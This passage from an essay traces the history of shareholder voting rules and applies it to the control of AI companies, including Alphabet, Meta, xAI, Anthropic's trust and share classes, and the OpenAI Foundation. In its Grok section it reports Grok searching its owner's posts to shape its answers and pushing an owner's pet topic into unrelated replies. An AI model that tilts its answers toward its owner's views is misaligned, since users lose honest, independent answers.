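The 51 farmers who sold their shares have no vote, but the cap still protects them, because everyone pays the same toll and their neighbours who kept shares vote to keep it low for their own sake. This is about the best that affected people without shares can hope for under a vote by shares. The protection depends on the company treating everyone alike. If a bank lends cheaply to its shareholders and refuses everyone else, capping its largest shareholder's votes does not help the people it refuses.

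The best evidence for this account is the pattern across industries. Pargendler and Hansmann tested it on companies in Brazil, England and France, and made the same case for the United States in a longer 2014 study, *The Evolution of Shareholder Voting Rights*. Limits were common among turnpikes, bridges, canals, banks and insurers, which often had a local monopoly and sold to their own shareholders. Manufacturers mostly had one vote per share, and New York's general law of 1811 for manufacturing companies required it. A cotton mill sold its cloth over a wide area to strangers, who could buy from another mill. If the limits had existed mainly to protect small investors, cotton mills would have needed them as much as bridge companies did, since a controlling shareholder can cheat the others in either business.

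Rules on attendance give a little more support. *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024), a legal history, cites figures showing that every New York bank charter between 1790 and 1825 let shareholders vote by proxy, meaning through someone else, but only 21 per cent of bridge charters did. A bridge company that made its shareholders vote in person probably expected them to live nearby.

English law fits less well. The Companies Act of 1862 made a graduated voting scale the default for any company that did not write its own rule, including manufacturers. Companies could and did opt out, but Parliament evidently thought the scale suitable for businesses whose shareholders were not their customers.

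### Small investors and members

In *Shareholder voting rights in early American corporations*, the economic historian Hilt (2013) defends the older view that limits on large shareholders' votes protected small investors from controlling shareholders. He studied the corporations that New York created up to 1825. In related work, he found that oppression of minority shareholders was a significant problem, and that among companies with publicly traded shares, those that curbed the power of large investors tended to be worth more. This is what one would expect if buyers paid extra for protection, whereas limits that served customers at the expense of profit should have lowered the share price.

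It is still a correlation, and well-run companies may have been more willing to adopt voting limits. It also leaves out companies whose shares did not trade, which would usually include village turnpikes.

Pargendler and Hansmann add that investor protection cannot explain why the limits went away, because small investors still needed protection. By 1900, according to Temple Law School, they had few legal protections left against a controlling shareholder, although they could still sue managers for breach of duty. But large shareholders had a strong reason to get rid of a rule that worked against them, which weakens this argument.

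Dunlavy attributes these voting limits to early Americans' view of a corporation as a body of members, rather like a town, in which a member's voice did not depend simply on wealth. She calls the later rule of one share, one vote "plutocratic". The comparison to a town was natural at the time. In the decade after Massachusetts adopted its 1780 constitution, about two-thirds of its acts of incorporation were for towns, districts and other units of local government. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1834 that a company did better when its members attended in person and exchanged opinions than when they sent proxies.

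But people had begun early on to distinguish business corporations from municipal and non-profit ones. In 1812 a Connecticut judge let the Hartford Bridge Company's shareholders vote by proxy on the ground that "monied institutions" were different. In *Early U.S. Business Corporations as Republics*, Wright prefers to call these companies "republics" rather than "democracies", because votes were only one of many checks on insiders who might enrich themselves.

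These explanations can all be partly true, and *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* reports that scholars have reached no consensus. Dunlavy's helps explain why a cap seemed ordinary in a charter, while Pargendler and Hansmann's better explains why bridge companies had caps and mill companies did not. Even with a cap, people who owned no shares had no vote, so caps answered only the part of the plutocracy objection about unequal power among shareholders.

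### What took the place of vote limits

Over the nineteenth century, one share, one vote became the normal rule. Hansmann and Pargendler attribute this to better ways of protecting customers. Cities and states took over roads, bridges and waterworks. Railways competed with canals and turnpikes, and later with one another. Public commissions began to control railway fares, and in 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation and agreements that restrain trade. The Act came too late to explain much of the change in voting rules, which was already well under way, but competition and public ownership had started earlier.

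Vote limits were also easy to evade. At the Bank of the United States, an investor who put 1,000 shares in the names of 1,000 friends could have controlled 1,000 votes instead of 30. Rival factions in the English East India Company had done this in the 1760s. Each shareholder there had one vote for holding 500 pounds of stock or more, so the factions split large holdings into 500-pound parcels and lent them to supporters before elections. Parliament responded in 1767 by requiring people to hold their stock for six months before they could vote. According to Temple Law School, limits on large shareholders declined because they made growing companies hard to manage.

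*Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* adds a cause that earlier historians had missed. As proxy voting spread, managers collected the votes of small shareholders who would never attend a meeting, and used them to stay in office. Graduated voting made this easier. On the Bank's scale, managers with the proxies of 31 people who owned one share each could outvote someone with 1,000 shares. Wealthy investors had the most to lose from bad managers, and one share, one vote gave them enough votes to resist. Capping large shareholders' votes could therefore protect managers, which is a real drawback.

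In return, small shareholders got cumulative voting, which many states adopted from the 1870s. It lets shareholders give all their votes for directors to one candidate. In a company with 100 shares and five board seats, each share carries five votes. Someone with 17 shares has 85 votes and can give them all to one candidate. The other shareholders have 415 votes, or 83 for each of five candidates, so they cannot keep that candidate off the board. By 1900 a dozen states had written the right to cumulative voting into their constitutions. Delaware, New Jersey and New York, the most popular states for incorporation in the twentieth century, never embraced it.

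### The residual claimant's incentives

The best-known modern defence of one share, one vote is *Voting in Corporate Law* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1983). It argues that shareholders should have the votes because they have the best reason to get each decision right. Suppose a company takes in 100 million dollars and owes 90 million to workers, suppliers and lenders. Shareholders, as the residual claimants, keep the other 10 million. If a good decision brings in another million, they get all of it, and if a bad one loses a million, they bear the whole loss. Everyone else receives the same 90 million either way.

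The same reasoning supports giving shareholders votes in proportion to their shares. A shareholder with 30 per cent of the shares gets 30 per cent of any gain from replacing a bad manager. Capping this person's votes at 5 per cent would leave them little power to act on that strong incentive, and would shift power to shareholders with less reason to pay attention. This argument counts equally against multi-class shares, which give founders a larger share of the votes than of the profits.

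All this assumes that the other claims are fixed. Suppose the company can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 15 million dollars or losing 30 million. On average, the company loses 7.5 million. But limited liability means that shareholders can lose only the 10 million they would otherwise have kept, so on average they gain 2.5 million, and workers and lenders absorb the rest of any loss. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that shareholders lose the right incentives when a company is close to insolvency. The same problem arises at a financially healthy AI company if one of its models could cause more damage than the company is worth.

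Nineteenth-century banks offer some evidence on who gains when large shareholders have less power. Bodenhorn (2012), in *Voting Rights, Share Concentration, and Leverage at Nineteenth-Century US Banks*, found that vote limits went with more widely spread ownership, and that banks with spread ownership ran less risk of bankruptcy or of running short of cash. Private banks at that time issued notes that circulated as money, and people who held the notes could lose out if the bank failed. They had no vote, but a rule about shareholders' votes may have made their money safer. (The borrowers whom a cautious bank turned down may have felt differently.)

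A customer's position isn't fixed either. The farmers' tolls depended on the vote, just as a chatbot's answers depend on its behaviour norms. The supplier who gets a mistaken email from an AI model has no contract with the company.

### Shareholders who mind about the damage

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Hart and Zingales accept that companies should serve their shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. People buy electric cars and free-range chicken at some cost to themselves. Someone who would spend 100 dollars of their own to prevent 120 dollars' worth of pollution may well want a company they partly own to do the same.

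Milton Friedman argued that a company should make money and let its shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree about things like gifts to charity, which a shareholder can make just as well as the company. But harm is often inseparable from the business, as in their example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder worried about shootings could put the dividend towards gun control, but it may be much more effective for Walmart to stop selling the magazines.

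They set this out in a small model. A company can choose a clean action, which earns a profit of π<sub>clean</sub> and does no damage, or a dirty one, which earns a higher profit π<sub>dirty</sub> and does damage *d* to people outside the company. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ between 0, for someone who ignores it, and 1, for someone who counts it like their own loss. The shareholder votes for the clean action when

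λ > (π<sub>dirty</sub> − π<sub>clean</sub>) / *d*.

If the dirty action earns 100 million dollars, the clean one earns 90 million and the damage is 40 million, the threshold is 10/40, or a quarter. People vote for the clean action if they care about strangers' losses more than a quarter as much as they care about their own. With a charitable gift, which is Friedman's case, each dollar of damage avoided costs a dollar of profit, so the threshold is 1 and nobody votes for the gift.

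Hart and Zingales assume that someone who owns one per cent of the company feels responsible for one per cent of the damage, so the size of the holding cancels out of the formula, and a large and a small holder with the same λ vote the same way. They make this assumption so that concern for others will not overwhelm the profit motive of small shareholders. If small shareholders felt responsible for all the damage, they would weigh it against a few cents of lost dividend, and almost any concern for others would make them vote for the clean action. Limiting the votes of large holders would then make companies cleaner. Under the original assumption, it would do so only if large holders cared less about strangers than small holders did.

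In the model, people still pay full price for shares in a dirty company if they had no part in the decision to be dirty. The stock market therefore gives managers no reason to be clean, and shareholders' concern has an effect only if someone asks for their views. Hart and Zingales recommend that shareholders vote on company policy as well as on directors. Because a vote matters only when it decides the result, they expect people to vote as if theirs were the deciding one, and therefore to weigh the damage along with the profit. Hart and Zingales point out in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders have pressed companies to take steps that may lower the companies' market value.

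This is a good answer to Friedman but only a partial answer to the plutocracy objection. In the earlier example of a norm that earns 1 billion dollars and costs the public 10 billion, the threshold is about a tenth, so moderately decent shareholders would reject it. But the people who suffer the damage still have no vote of their own, which Rainborough wanted for even the poorest man in England. They depend on the shareholders' decency and on whether the shareholders know how large the damage is.

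Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, estimate that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about 29 per cent of the votes at a typical company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies in 2024. Most of the money they invest belongs to other people. When State Street campaigned for more women on boards, the other two joined in, and 495 American companies added at least one female director, an effect much like that of a government mandate. Hart and colleagues argue that this power lacks legitimacy with both the funds' investors and the public.

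Funds have begun to let investors choose a voting policy. Hart and colleagues expect this to fail because most people won't bother to choose, and those who do will hand the power to a few advisory firms. They propose that each fund choose an assembly of its investors by lottery, which would decide or recommend how the fund votes on environmental, social and political questions. An assembly could give ordinary savers time to study an AI company's norms for AI behaviour. But the assembly would weaken the link between wealth and influence only if small savers had about the same chance of being selected as millionaires, and people with no money in the fund would still be excluded.

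### Which protections AI users have

Competition protects people who use AI more than the other protections that replaced vote limits. A farmer had only one bridge to cross, while a chatbot user can switch to a rival in a few minutes, though switching is harder for a business that has built its software around one model. Competition law can stop AI companies from buying up or shutting out their rivals, but it does little to regulate norms for AI behavior. Every company could independently adopt the same unwelcome norm without breaking competition law.

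The other protections are weaker. No commission approves a model's norms as commissions once approved railway fares. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, which is closer to a safety inspection than to fare approval. Public provision exists on a small scale. In 2025, for example, Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus.

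The comparison with the bridge fails in two ways. All the farmers wanted a low toll, so those with votes protected the interests of those without votes. Chatbot users disagree about whether a model should help with a tobacco company's business plan, and a user who owned shares would represent only users who shared their view. The bigger difference is that competition protects customers, sometimes by harming others. A customer in a hurry may prefer a model that cancels contracts without checking with a person first. If competition gives the customer that model, a supplier whose contract it cancels is worse off and has to turn to regulators and the courts.

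## Shareholders and mission bodies at today's AI companies

The Bank of the United States gave large shareholders fewer votes per share than small ones. Several of today's biggest AI companies give their founders more votes per share than other investors. They issue multi-class shares, which carry different numbers of votes, and the founders keep the class with the most. A pension fund with billions of dollars in such a company can have less say than a founder who receives a small part of the profits. Votes at these companies depend more on who founded the business than on how much money each shareholder has in it, contrary to the assumption behind the plutocracy objection.

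### Ten votes a share at Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet, which owns Google and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has Class A shares with one vote, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. In early 2025 it had about 5.8 billion Class A shares, 0.85 billion Class B and 5.5 billion Class C. The Class B shares therefore made up about 7 per cent of the company and carried about 59 per cent of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held nearly nine-tenths of them. That gave the two men about 52 per cent of the votes through shares amounting to some 6 per cent of the company. (They also owned Class C shares, which raised their part of the profits but not their votes.)

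Meta has only one-vote and ten-vote shares. Mark Zuckerberg held nearly all of the roughly 340 million ten-vote shares, and other people held most of the 2.2 billion one-vote shares. This gave him about 61 per cent of the votes and between 13 and 14 per cent of the equity.

A founder needs to own little of a company to control it this way. Suppose the founder owns a fraction *b* of the voting shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one. The founder has a majority when 10*b* is greater than 1 − *b*, which means owning more than one-eleventh of the voting shares, or about 9.1 per cent. If half of the company's shares carry no vote, the founder needs only about 4.5 per cent of the total. In 2014 Google created non-voting Class C shares, which have let it pay staff and buy other companies in stock without reducing its founders' share of the votes.

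By Easterbrook and Fischel's reasoning, this is a bad arrangement because Zuckerberg has most of the power over Meta's decisions but bears only about 13 cents of each dollar that a poor one costs the company. Investors buy the shares anyway. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed slightly. Founders of sought-after companies can demand more votes, so the share structure may explain little of the difference. The figures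 also measure only investors' returns, which a norm that harms strangers could raise.

### What outside shareholders can ask for

A shareholder in an American company can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting after holding as little as $2,000 of its stock for three years. The vote is usually advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority. Boards still dislike losing, and many negotiate before the vote.

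In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital put much the same proposal to Meta and Alphabet. The firm asked each company to report every year on the risks from false information that its generative AI produced or spread, and on how well its countermeasures worked. Both boards opposed the proposal, which won about 17 per cent of the votes cast at Meta and 18 per cent at Alphabet.

If insiders cast a fraction *c* of the votes and all oppose a proposal that wins a fraction *t*, its support among everyone else is *t*/(1 − *c*). Because many small shareholders don't vote, Zuckerberg cast about two-thirds of the votes at Meta, which means roughly half of the remaining votes supported Arjuna's proposal. At Alphabet, the same calculation gives about two-fifths. These are estimates, but they are close enough to show that the other shareholders were nearly evenly split and that the founders' votes made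 the defeats much larger.

Apple offers a comparison because each of its shares carries one vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal won 37.5 per cent of the vote, a figure that needs no adjustment for a founder's block of shares. It also failed, but support from more than a third of shareholders is harder for a board to dismiss than support from a sixth.

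Shareholders have also repeatedly asked Alphabet to adopt one share, one vote. The proposal tends to win around 30 per cent of the total vote, including something like 70 per cent of the votes the founders don't control, but the founders' votes defeat it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, has made it easier for companies to keep such proposals off the ballot. A company may leave out proposals about its ordinary business unless they raise an important policy issue. In February 2025 SEC staff announced that they would judge an issue by its importance to the company itself. Previously, importance to society had been enough. A proposal about harm to outsiders therefore has a better chance if the harm would also hurt the company. In November 2025 the staff stopped ruling on most requests to exclude proposals for the season that ran to September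 2026. A company could leave a proposal out on its own judgment, and a shareholder who objected had to sue or complain in public. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets companies restrict proposals to holders of at least 3 per cent of the shares or 1 million dollars' worth, so shareholders may need a large stake to make a proposal as well as to sway the vote.

Most savers never see these ballots. Someone who invests in an index fund owns part of the fund, and the fund owns the shares. The fund's manager therefore casts the votes, usually through a small team that applies one written policy to thousands of companies. BlackRock and Vanguard are two of the three managers whose influence Hart and colleagues measured. In the year to June 2024, BlackRock supported about 4 per cent of the environmental and social proposals it voted on, and Vanguard supported none of about 400 in the United States. Both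 explained that many proposals asked for too much detail or had little to do with the company's financial value. That is a respectable reason for someone managing retirement savings, but it means that a saver who cares how a chatbot behaves has given the vote to someone who mainly considers whether the behaviour affects the share price.

Arjuna's proposal at Meta would have failed even if BlackRock and Vanguard had followed a different policy, because Mark Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes.

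### Grok and its owner

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, shows what can happen when one owner has control and strong views. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to some public good, and it dropped that status the following year. It merged with his social network, X, in March 2025. His rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026 and has since sold shares to the public, in what Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026) describes as a record 75-billion-dollar debut.

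When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, then answered "Israel". Its visible reasoning and search queries showed this step, and other users got similar results.

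Willison found no instruction to consult Musk's views in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. He guessed that the model had inferred whose product it was. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It said that when Grok was asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

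If that account is right, the search was a side effect of training, and nobody at xAI decided that Grok should share its owner's politics. The company removed the behaviour once it became embarrassing. Other episodes look more deliberate. In May 2025 Grok started answering unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. In July 2025 Musk apologised on X for an answer in which Grok had named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to fix it. The *New York Times* later reported that by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates, one of Musk's regular themes.

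At OpenAI, a change to the Model Spec passes through several departments, whereas an owner who can promise a fix overnight doesn't need to win a vote or persuade a committee. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice an owner's changes, though it reveals little about what the company did in training.

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. The people in the photographs were often those who most needed protection from Grok, but they had no stake in xAI, and many had never used Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, authorities in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature, which shareholders did not vote on at any stage.

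### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This writes a version of stakeholder theory into the company's legal duties. But Delaware lets only shareholders sue over a failure to balance these interests, so a supplier whose contract Claude cancels by mistake cannot sue on that ground. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the shares or 2 million dollars' worth, whichever is less.

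The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to ensure that the company's purpose affects its decisions. It has seats for five trustees, and under the filing it elects and can remove a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements should insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. Trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke, chair of the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, joined them in July. In late October, the other trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat was empty.

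The trustees also choose their own successors, for one-year terms, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis of the company's charter as it stood before the listing. The board then had seven seats. Common shareholders elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Preferred shareholders elected one. The trust could elect the other four but had left one of those seats empty since May.

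The planned listing adds a power for the founders. Anthropic will have five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Part of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
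| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic is putting 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The founders together own about a tenth. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people with less than 6 per cent of the equity can settle almost any general vote. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote follows the split in the Class A votes, and only then can public shareholders' votes decide the result.

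At Alphabet and Meta, a founder who sells enough ten-vote shares loses control, whereas the Class F share keeps the founders in control however much equity they sell. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Each would then hold about 48 million shares, less than a third of one per cent of the company, but together they would keep the same voting majority. The share lapses only when fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Dario Amodei will also vote the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Giving the money away reduces the founders' incentive to profit from a harmful norm, the danger in ordinary voting by shares, but it does not address their other motives, such as a wish to win or an unusual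 view of what is good for people.

Outside investors can therefore block very little. The company warns buyers of Class A shares in its filing that they generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any vote. Amazon and Google have supplied billions of dollars and hold mostly non-voting shares, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12 per cent. Investors keep some influence through contracts. Google can tie 30 billion dollars of its funding to revenue targets, which the company has blacked out in the public copies.

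When Anthropic set up the trust, it let large enough majorities of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will really run the company only once enough founders have left. Employees who leave for a competitor, even in protest, lose their voting shares.

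For years outsiders could not check any of this. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described a body that could fill most of the board and block major decisions under unpublished terms. Investor-protection law then required the company to publish the trust agreement as an exhibit to its share offering, which let the public see who controlled it.

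None of these bodies writes the norms. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees choose most of the directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and staff decide how Claude behaves. A trustee who disliked a passage in Claude's constitution could argue against it, or help replace directors until someone changed it. The power to replace directors is strong in a crisis but clumsy for settling a dispute about tobacco. Trustees can also object in public, because Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust.

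### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later set up a business beneath it to raise money from investors. The charity's board controlled the business. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote. But Microsoft, the largest of them, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also had shares to sell in a deal that the crisis had put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

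That episode is the best available evidence of what a mission body can do when investors and staff both oppose it. The board had every formal power it needed and still lost. It can fairly be blamed for explaining itself badly and having no successor whom the staff would accept, but a body that can only remove people still depends on others being willing to stay.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation then owned about 26 per cent of the Group, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received the right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can remove any of them. Microsoft could appoint none, although it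 owned slightly more of the company. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors.

Under Delaware law, shareholders vote on mergers and on changes to a company's charter, but only after its board has proposed them. Holders of a special class of shares can also veto changes that would remove that class's rights. Investors in the Group can therefore vote down some deals, but they cannot outvote the Foundation to take away its power to appoint directors.

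The reorganisation also needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to object, and they obtained conditions. On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. These conditions are worded more strongly than Anthropic's duty to balance interests, and voters in the two states elect the officials who secured them.

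The weak point is that the two boards overlap. At the reorganisation, every member of the Foundation's board was also a director of the Group, except the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The conditions require the Foundation to have a second director from outside the Group's board within a year. Directors who have approved a product launch on the Group's board will not readily overrule it on the Foundation's, although a wholly separate board would know less about the product.

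OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec, not the Foundation. The safety committee can stop a release, but that power is poorly suited to a rule about tone or about whom the model should check with before it sends an email. The structure also hasn't faced public shareholders yet. According to Wiredesk, OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay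 very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

It could have cost investors a lot of money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. If a six-week delay pushed back all growth at that rate by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay. That is an upper limit, because the company kept selling its existing models and improving them in other ways.

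The passage announcing the decision begins "We recently decided" and names no board, trust or committee, so it is unclear who made the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents the announcement as a disclosure by the chief executive, in a sequel to his September essay on slowing AI development. Executives normally settle questions such as when to start a training run, perhaps after telling the board.

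Investors almost certainly could not have stopped the delay. Under Delaware law, the board runs the company, and shareholders cannot order a training run to begin. In October the board had six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the dispute had gone to that board with the two Amodeis in favour of the delay, opponents would have needed all four of the other votes, so the investors' single director would have had to win over every director the trust had elected. The listing would weaken the investors' position further, because the Class F share lets the founders elect every director the trust does not.

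A lawsuit would have been no more promising. Directors of a public benefit corporation may trade profit for the company's purpose if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and stay within the bounds of sound judgment, and a six-week delay for security is hardly outside those bounds. Investors could have threatened to withhold money, but Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The revenue targets in Google's agreement might have made a year-long delay painful, which is one reason not to draw broad conclusions from a six-week delay.

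The same vote count also limited the trust's power. Suppose its three sitting directors had wanted the delay, and the Amodeis and the investors' director had not. The board would have split three to three, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have cast the deciding vote. To force a delay, the trust would have had to fill its empty seat with a fourth director. Perhaps it would have done so in a real dispute, but it had left the seat empty for at least five months.

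So the delay is good evidence that investors could not make Anthropic hurry, but very little evidence about the trust. A founder who controlled an ordinary company, as Zuckerberg controls Meta, could have done the same on his own authority. A harder test would be a disagreement in which the chief executive wanted to press on and the trustees did not, but none has become public. There is some reason to expect one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on the structure, and Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did too. A month later, Anthropic had briefly slowed down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for laws setting speed limits for the whole industry, which suggests that he does not expect one company's restraint to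 be enough.

### Restraint on capital, or rule by a few

A defender of these bodies can point out that they satisfy the plutocracy objection. The largest investors in Anthropic and OpenAI cannot change a behaviour norm by buying more shares. Amazon could double its investment in Anthropic and still have no ordinary vote. If the danger is that wealthy people set the rules for everyone because they are wealthy, both companies have done more to prevent it than Meta, and much more than xAI. The delay is a modest example of a company spending its investors' money on other people's safety.

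A critic can answer that the votes have gone to very few people. At Anthropic, four founders can decide a general vote, and four or five trustees pick most of the board and one another. At OpenAI, the Foundation's directors do the same. No user, supplier or person in an altered photograph elected any of them. The objection's second premise is that people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect their interests, and this counts against control by trustees, even wise ones, as much as control by rich shareholders.

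Societies let unelected people make some important decisions. Bernanke set American interest rates for eight years, but a president chose him, the Senate confirmed him twice, and Congress could have rewritten the Federal Reserve's powers at any time. His seat at Anthropic has no such connection to voters. The OpenAI Foundation has a weak one through the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who answer to voters in their own states but not to people elsewhere.

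The critic seems right about who has a say, and the defender seems right that investors have less of one. Which point matters more depends partly on the decision. When the decision is whether to delay training, the main danger is that investors will want to hurry, so having directors who don't profit from speed may be enough. When it concerns a norm on which decent people disagree, such as how readily a model should help sell cigarettes, owning no shares doesn't help a trustee know what smokers' families would want. Anthropic could let outsiders choose some of the trustees, by election or by lottery, and the trustees would still own no stock. The trust had an empty seat in October, and under its published rules only the sitting trustees could fill it.

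## Bostrom's proposal to open AI companies to investors worldwide

Once Anthropic lists its shares, the public will be able to buy part of its profits but almost none of the control. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a company that would offer both by selling voting shares to people and governments worldwide. Bostrom is not strongly convinced that this "open global investment" model is the best one. He worked it out mainly so that people could compare it with other plans for developing AGI, such as a government project. He also thinks it would be easier to adopt than most alternatives because it is close to what already exists.

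### A company that anyone could buy into

Bostrom's fullest example is a single American company, AGI Corp, with three classes of share. All three pay out part of the profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A. Classes B and C might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and founders could receive some of Class C. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of America's rivals, could buy shares up to a high limit, perhaps 20 per cent per country. The numbers are illustrative, and Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely.

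The American government would regulate AGI Corp. It could block an unsafe product, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. It might also help the company get ahead by subsidizing it or letting it buy its competitors. In another version of the proposal, several companies compete, much as they do now. Bostrom doesn't favor either version.

In return for foreign money, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Governments break promises, so Bostrom looks for ways to make this one binding. One is the Fifth Amendment to the American constitution, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Foreign shareholders can enforce it in American courts. A treaty gives them less security, because Congress can override it with a later law. In 1946, for example,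 Congress cut Britain off from atomic technology, even though Britain had helped to develop the bomb under written agreements that promised continued cooperation.

The company could also put data centres in several countries, so that no single government could seize them all. Bostrom suggests giving foreign governments cryptographic keys to the American data centres. Each government would regularly send a signed message, and the machines would stop if too few messages arrived. With nine governments and a threshold of four messages, six governments would have to withhold their messages to shut the machines down.

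### Why Bostrom wants many owners

Bostrom wants to rely on property law because it is old and people trust it more than they would trust an institution invented for AGI. He also thinks the plan has a realistic chance because it requires little from the companies and governments that now hold power. He expects influential shareholders to resist any attempt to seize the company, and he thinks rival countries that can invest have less cause for hostility and slightly less reason to race. The benefits and influence would also reach more people than if a few insiders or one country kept them.

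Only the last of these reasons has much to do with ordinary people. The first two are strongest if the shareholders are rich or politically powerful. In the first version of the paper, Bostrom compares the idea to multinationals bringing in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts. The families protect the project because they have money in it and the government listens to them, whereas a farm worker with one share would have too little influence to help.

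This makes the model an unusual test of the plutocracy objection. Bostrom wants wealthy people to have a stake because they could otherwise wreck the project. He does not say that they will choose better rules. His reasoning is a version of the bargaining argument for giving investors a say, and it supports giving them as much as it takes to keep them cooperative, which might be dividends alone.

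### The fairness calculation

Bostrom nevertheless uses the Gini coefficient to argue that his model is fairer than an American government project. The coefficient measures how unequally people share something, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to almost 1 if one person has everything.

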